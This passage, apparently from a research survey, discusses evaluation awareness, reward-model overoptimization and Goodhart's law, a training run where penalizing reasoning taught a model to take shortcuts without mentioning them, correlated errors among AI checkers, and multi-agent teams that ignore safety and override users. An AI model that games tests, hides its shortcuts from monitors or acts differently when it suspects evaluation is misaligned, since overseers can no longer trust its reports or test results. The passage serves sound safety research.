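The difference between prompted and unprompted awareness became important when outside organizations tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deception and similar behavior. According to the system card, a report that Anthropic published with the model, Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment.

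That was a reasonable decision, because a safe model and one that behaves well only in tests could both have produced those results. Clear misbehavior would have been more informative, but it can be ambiguous too. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognizes that its actions have no real consequences.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and compared it with two older models. Anthropic published the results in the same system card:

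| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test in a pair of transcripts | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognizes a single transcript as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognizing tests and the least likely to mention them. Someone who saw only the first row would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about several recent system cards, where falling rates of such remarks may mean that a model recognizes tests less often or just that it mentions them less often. The rate also depends on the test, since Apollo's tests evidently prompted many more of these remarks than the institute's did.

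Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six openly available models. Linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19. Because such remarks were rare, even a perfect probe would have had a correlation of only about 0.4, but in four of the six models the probe predicted them no better than a random direction did.

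Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods that use a model's activations to detect unspoken awareness of being tested. None worked reliably, so activations are not yet a dependable substitute for the model's remarks.

### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

Test results carry over to deployment even if a model recognizes every test, as long as it doesn't act on that recognition. Some of the evidence is reassuring. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that a reasoning model's own remarks about being in a test barely change what it does. Donnelly and colleagues found that adding or removing such remarks in the reasoning of openly available models had at most small effects on their answers. Kaplan also cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that how well a model recognizes tests does not determine whether it acts on that recognition or how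 well it can control it. A high score on EvalDetectBench therefore doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an agent runs into warnings, restrictions or other obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than the fact that it is being tested.

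These results don't show that awareness is harmless. A model may still recognize a test after its remark about the test is removed from its reasoning, and Heidari and colleagues' results suggest the remark and the recognition are only loosely connected. Telling a model that it is in a test may also change little if the model already suspected one. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still put the probability of an evaluation at 15 to 55 percent when their instructions said they were deployed.

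Other studies found larger effects. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed the activations associated with test awareness instead of the model's words. This significantly affected safety behavior, but the effect differed between models.

Two versions of Claude also differed in how they responded to a sign that they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post by the forum user peralice, describes giving both models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When a line at the start said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if the result holds up, a finding that awareness hardly affects one model may not apply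 even to the next version.

Developers could try to make models behave consistently even when they recognize a test, which would bring the second bracket in the formula to zero. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that the company hasn't fully achieved it. In 43 percent of the transcripts from automated audits, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. The percentage could be the same whether the model became more careful or more careless.

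### Why realistic tasks help even if models are suspicious

Evaluators can also reduce the first bracket, the difference in how often the model suspects a test. They can do this without eliminating suspicion, by making it as common in tests as in deployment. In the example at the start of this section, the model suspected a test in 40 percent of deployment cases. If it also did so in 40 percent of test cases, the misbehavior rate would be 6.4 percent in both, even though suspicion changes this model's behavior a great deal.

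Souly and colleagues apply this argument to suspicion that comes from the task. A strange or sensitive request may make a model suspect it is being tested, but the same request would do so in deployment too. If the mix of tasks is the same in both, the test is still representative. The suspicion also has to arise in the same kinds of cases. A model could have the same overall rate of suspicion in both settings and still behave differently if it suspected tests mainly during dangerous tasks in one and mainly during harmless tasks in the other.

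One way to get the right mix is to take it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next response. The new model showed evaluation awareness about as often as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests.

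The researchers then compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84 percent of the time. For the kinds that involve disallowed content, such as sexual material, they were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. Realistic conversations improved the forecasts, but lower evaluation awareness may not be the main reason, because these conversations also cover a wider and more typical range of requests.

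The forecasts could still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that a misbehavior they call calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, particularly in how tools work. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the method did not clearly beat the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model.

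Replayed conversations also contain text that an earlier model wrote. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in such conversations, but which model wrote the originals still affected how real the conversations looked. For agents, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes running the model inside the real surrounding software instead of imitating that software.

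A simple check is to compare how often a model mentions tests during testing and in deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam mentioned them about as often in deployment as in most of the report's safety tests. The exception was a jailbreak test, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. But a model can recognize far more tests than it mentions, as Opus 4.6 did.

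Real conversations are little help in testing how models would handle tasks that people don't yet give to AI. No company has a large record of models with unsupervised control over safety research, for example, so evaluators have to invent such situations. They can make the environment realistic, but they can't know how suspicious a model would be if it really had that job. Even if a model never failed the test, evaluators could only put an upper bound on its likely failure rate under the test's conditions.

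## Does a measure that tracks what we want keep tracking it under optimization?

Developers use measurements to train models as well as to test them. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For language models, the proxy is often the score from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

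The invariance claim is that a proxy well correlated with the goal remains a good guide to it however hard developers train on the proxy, at least if the trained model stays close to the starting model. A sensible argument for this is that if a reward model usually matches people's judgments of answers it was not trained on, higher-scoring answers should usually be better. The reward model's errors should also be smallest on answers like those it was trained on, which are the ones the starting model tends to produce.

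### Goodhart's law

The main objection to the claim that a measure keeps tracking what we want under optimization is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In an early AI example, an agent that learned to play a racing video game got a high score without ever finishing the course.

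Taken literally, the claim is false for almost any imperfect proxy. Canale cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that some change in behavior will raise one reward function and lower another, unless the two rank all possible behaviors identically or one of them is constant. The useful question is how far training can go before it makes such a change.

A proxy can also fail because it never tracked what we want. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. But the two rewards were barely correlated during the run, so this is weak evidence about proxies that track the true reward at first.

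### How far training can go

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, and then optimized against the proxies. As optimization increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept improving, a pattern called reward-model overoptimization.

They measured optimization by how far the new model had moved from the starting one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

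K = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and P(y) is the new model's. K is zero if the two models behave identically. It grows when the new model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave.

The simplest way to optimize is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The usual formula for K is then log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers. For this method, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

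gain in gold score = d·(a − b·d), with d = √K.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at K = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At K = 16 the gain is back to zero.

The peak's location depends on the proxy. According to Canale's summary of this work, larger proxy models led to higher gold scores, while the size of the model being optimized made little difference across the two sizes tested. In other experiments, with misspecified rewards, more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

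The amount of human feedback matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain from M comparisons between answers:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model stops raising this limit once K reaches about log(pM). More data allows more optimization, but very slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

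Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score did rise roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted existing answers, rather than training a model on the proxy.

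Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the construction that achieves these gains, the proxy is the best estimate the data allow, and optimizing it harder never lowers the expected true reward. A decline must have another cause, such as flaws in how real reward models learn.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new feedback as the main model changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues' experiments used one AI's scores in place of human judgment, so the survey overstates their results when it says they prove Goodhart's law.

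### How often extreme errors occur

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify another variable that the claim omits. They split the proxy score into two parts:

U = V + E,

where U is the proxy score, V is the true value and E is the error. What happens under strong optimization depends on how often E takes extreme values.

A quantity is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. Height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. If two strangers' heights add up to four meters, both are probably tall, but if their fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

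Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer with a proxy score of t then has an expected true value of t/2. A score of 10 most likely comes from a true value and an error of about 5 each, because two 5s are far more likely than a 10 and a 0.

If the error instead has a heavy-tailed distribution, also with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between proxy and true value is still about 0.71. The figures below use a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

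| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

At a score of 2, the proxy with heavy-tailed errors is the better guide. But a high score on that proxy most likely comes from one very large error on an ordinary answer, so the expected true value falls back toward the average of 0.

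Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Only about one heavy-tailed error in 4,800 is above 10, so a developer who checked 1,000 typical answers would probably not see one, whereas strong optimization selects for answers with errors that large.

### Why staying close may not help

To keep a model close to its starting point, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Training then maximizes

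average U − β·K,

where β is the price of moving away. A high β keeps the model close, and a low β lets it move further.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, lowering the penalty weight β raises average true value. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since the measure U is true value V plus error E, this factor is e^(V/β)·e^(E/β). Because V and E are independent, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of V, so a lower β favors better answers. In the normal example, the average true value is 1/β, so halving β doubles it. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided true value has no upper limit.

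When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high proxy score while barely changing from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's scores exceed a high threshold t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The new model raises that probability to 10/t by multiplying the probability of every answer above t by the same factor. The average score then rises by about 15. If the starting probability is instead e^(−t), which is a light tail, raising it to 10/t in the same way raises the average by about 10. The table shows how much K each change uses.

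| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | K, heavy tail | K, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays the same. Replacing 10 with a larger number would increase the gain, and the KL divergence would still shrink toward zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily large gain is possible with an arbitrarily small KL divergence for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and that a language model can achieve this word by word.

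The true value, meanwhile, barely changes. In the last row, the model behaves almost exactly as it did at the start 99.9 percent of the time. If true value is light-tailed, its average must return to the starting level as K approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy score rises without limit and the model is no better than before.

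The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and K, so true value could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds K at a fixed target. In that case, once the reward is very high, a model may increase it more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

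The Rényi divergence penalty proposed in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) could close the loophole, because it penalizes making very rare answers common much more heavily than the KL penalty does. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the penalties for the three heavy-tailed changes in the table would be 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8, so the penalty grows with the threshold instead of vanishing. In the paper's experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order penalties of this kind kept proxy and gold scores closer together than the KL penalty did. But the paper's guarantee only limits how far the proxy score can inflate, so a model could satisfy it without getting any better.

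### Which errors real reward models make

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random text were ambiguous.

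Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also used a search method to build sequences that Starling would score highly. A model that used the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 while increasing K by more than 13.

These results are some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Also, a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

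The bigger problem is the assumption that errors are independent of true value. Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall under optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, because whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make an answer worse. They acknowledge that the errors might instead have been heavy-tailed.

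One of their examples shows how much independence matters. True value is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exactly right for answers with a true value below −1 or above 1, and for the mediocre answers in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But an answer with a proxy score of 8 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because a true value of 8 is so much rarer. However high the score, the expected true value never climbs past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

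Future rewards may also be heavy-tailed for good reason. A developer would naturally reward a stock-trading agent with its profits, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but the agent would then have no incentive to limit a loss once it passed the cap. The shape of the distribution matters even with a cap. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies proxy scores with a maximum of 1 and uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. It finds that the tail affects how aggressively one can safely select answers.

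### Written reasoning as a measure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. For example, if a model games a test instead of solving the problem, its reasoning often shows this. The frequency of such reasoning is a useful measure of cheating, but whether it stays useful depends on whether developers also train the model on that measure.

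In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. They cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize the content of a model's reasoning.

A model can avoid a penalty of this kind by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for a shortcut that the model discusses is 0.5. An open shortcut then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but a silent one still earns 1. As with rewards for verdicts that nobody can verify, training favors whatever earns the most, which here is taking the shortcut silently.

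Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the language of shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who measured cheating by the language in the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was a success.

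If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make it easier for them to learn to leave things out. The reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, when the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts.

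Unlike a reward model, written reasoning can be kept out of the training reward and used only to check the finished model. But if developers repeatedly discard models whose reasoning looks bad, they are still selecting for reasoning that looks good. This pressure is much weaker than in direct training. By the formula for picking the best of N, choosing among 16 finished models adds a K of at most about 1.8.

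## Are several AI systems as safe together as each is alone?

Developers who don't fully trust one measure or overseer often add another. They may have one language model check another's work, or divide a task among several AI agents. Two invariance claims support these arrangements. One is that a second AI checker will catch what the first misses, whichever models they are. The other is that a group of well-behaved agents will behave well, however people organize it.

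Both arguments omit dependence between the systems. If one checker misses 10 percent of false claims and another misses 5 percent, both will miss the same claim 0.5 percent of the time only if their errors are independent. They may instead tend to make the same mistakes, which would raise that rate. Similarly, a team in which every agent would object to something harmful has many chances to stop it, but an agent may act differently because other agents are around.

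### How often two checkers share a mistake

Error correlation is the degree to which two systems make mistakes on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how it affects false agreement, which is when two checkers both accept a false claim. They consider only claims that are false. Checker 1 wrongly accepts a share p_1 of them, and checker 2 a share p_2. The derivation is short:

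1. Let E_1 be 1 if checker 1 accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E_2 in the same way. Their averages are p_1 and p_2.
2. The product E_1·E_2 is 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.
3. The covariance of the errors is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, or FA − p_1·p_2.
4. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(p_1(1 − p_1)) and √(p_2(1 − p_2)).

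Solving for FA gives

FA = p_1·p_2 + ρ·√(p_1(1 − p_1))·√(p_2(1 − p_2)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Both accept the false claim | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
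| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5 percent, because the better checker accepts only 5 percent of false claims. But that worst case is still ten times the rate expected if the checkers' errors were independent, even though each checker is equally accurate in both cases.

### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

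similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 49 percent of the questions and both wrong on 9 percent. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, or 3 percent of all questions, so chance agreement is 52 percent. If the models actually agree on 76 percent of the questions, they exceed chance by 24 points out of a possible 48, and their similarity is 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top answer.

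Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The tests were multiple choice and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may differ in current models or in open-ended work.

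Even if checkers' errors keep becoming more correlated as the checkers improve, two checkers may still let fewer errors through. Suppose each checker's error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent while the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of cases in which both err falls from 7.2 to 5.5 percent. But the second checker adds less than before, because the share of the first checker's errors that it catches falls from 64 to 45 percent.

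Similarity also biases grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model answered 51 percent correctly and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

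### Why a different model family may not help much

Choosing a checker from another model family did not reliably reduce false agreement when Gorbett and colleagues tested this remedy on 15 openly available models from five families. The models judged statements from five datasets, and the researchers read each model's verdict from its activations with a linear probe. On average, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

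The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose a developer has one checker with a 20 percent error rate and is choosing a partner for it:

| Partner's error rate | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Reducing the correlation by 0.10 helps about as much as choosing a partner whose error rate is five points lower, so almost all of the benefit disappears if the more independent partner is five points less accurate.

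Two of the five families in the study contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, so they made the pairs across families look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left those two families out, false agreement was 8.4 percent both within and across families with one type of probe, and still fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with the other. The drop was no longer clear once they compared models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

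Accuracy also explains most of the difference between probes and the models' own text answers. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The independence term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent.

However, these checkers were wrong about a fifth of the time. With very accurate checkers, the independence term almost vanishes and correlation matters more. If both have a 1 percent error rate and a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is about 0.37 percent, and the independence term contributes only 0.01 percentage points of that. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 then lowers false agreement by 27 percent, compared with 16 percent for checkers with a 20 percent error rate. Diversity could therefore help more in the systems developers would most want to use. The models also judged only fixed statements. Gorbett and colleagues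 think errors may be more correlated when models judge each other's work.

### Adding more checkers

Correlation also limits what a larger panel can do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth with

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators often disagreed, so some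 of the shared mistakes may have been defensible readings.

Even when every pair of checkers has a low error correlation, the whole panel can fail together more often than it would if the checkers were independent. Suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they fail together one time in eight. But suppose there are four equally likely cases: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each checker is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail together one time in four.

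Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures it on 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small number, the size of the difference is uncertain. No vote among the models' answers could have produced the right answer to those problems. Debate with a weak judge has a related weakness, since a critic that shares the other AI's mistake will not object to it.

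### When well-behaved agents work as a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. Teams did better on business goals but followed ethical guidelines less closely. On a seven-point ethics scale, the gap for Claude Opus 4.1 was 2.92 points, and still 2.27 points after excluding cases where an agent refused the task. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so having many agents who could object didn't give the team many chances to stop.

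A follow-up paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

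In one version, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that couldn't message each other, and all nine ran on the same model. With every model tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

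These figures suggest that the gap grows with capability, but that pattern didn't hold in a second task, where the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted many views without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most of the other models had smaller ones. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

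#### Who checks the whole system?

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. This can outweigh the advantage of having more agents. Suppose, for example, that a coder working alone has a 90 percent chance of testing the finished program. If each of eight coders independently had the same chance, at least one would almost certainly test it. But if working in a team lowers each coder's chance to 10 percent, there is a 43 percent chance that nobody will test it (0.9^8).

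To look for this in the sepsis task, the researchers had a language model read the records of each run. It noted whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, before and after accounting for those three behaviors. The gains are in percentage points of sepsis cases caught:

| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain after accounting for the behaviors | Share explained |
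|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The three behaviors account for most of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them at random, and the model that labeled the records had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

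The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. The project manager wrote the document, which set out the safety requirements. It didn't lead agents to test the program more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious in their own parts of the work. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. It brought teams back to the level of a single agent in the sepsis task and to within a few points of it in the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

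Having agents review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem, even when they were explicitly told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Giving one agent responsibility for safety, and the authority to act on it, worked better than making everyone responsible.

### One agent per user or one for everyone?

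The agents in those teams all had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. They built four simulated settings:

- agents share a budget for computing;
- agents share a clinic's calendar;
- agents arrange a group order or booking;
- agents try to get their code changes into a release before a deadline.

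In each of four settings, the researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for every user, with a team that had one agent per user. Across 77 scenarios and five models, teams produced worse group outcomes than the coordinator in every setting. When the agents in a team could not communicate, performance collapsed completely in two of the settings.

Group orders and bookings show how this can happen without any agent meaning harm. In one case, a user had to eat early because of a medication schedule. Across 25 such scenarios, the coordinator met the user's request about twice as often as the team did. *Worse Together* traces much of the problem to timing. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. When the agent had the request in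 view, the final order met it 56 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 percent otherwise.

The researchers then reran failed attempts with different remedies. With Claude Opus 5, a simple rerun succeeded 45.5 percent of the time. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised this only to 47.4 percent, since a lead that hasn't seen a request can't honor it. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised it to 73.1 percent. A lead did help when agents shared a computing budget, so the right remedy depends on what is missing.

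Agents also overrode one another's users. In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against a user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues don't claim that this caused the worse outcomes.

#### When every agent makes the same choice

Groups can also fail because their members are too similar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents starting work on a game, 18 of which gave their code branch the same name. That is harmless, but in another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

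*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested the effect of similarity between agents. Groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent saw a number in its instructions, and everyone in a group got either the same number or different ones, drawn from the same set in both conditions. With the model Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when their numbers matched and 7.25 when they differed. The agents chose the most popular option almost equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. But one of the other models, Haiku, chose the same option in every condition, so different numbers can't help if a model ignores them.

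### How far the simulations can be trusted

Simulations let researchers keep the model and the task the same and change only how the agents work together, so they are good evidence that the arrangement matters. They are also enough to refute the claim that well-behaved agents always form a well-behaved group.

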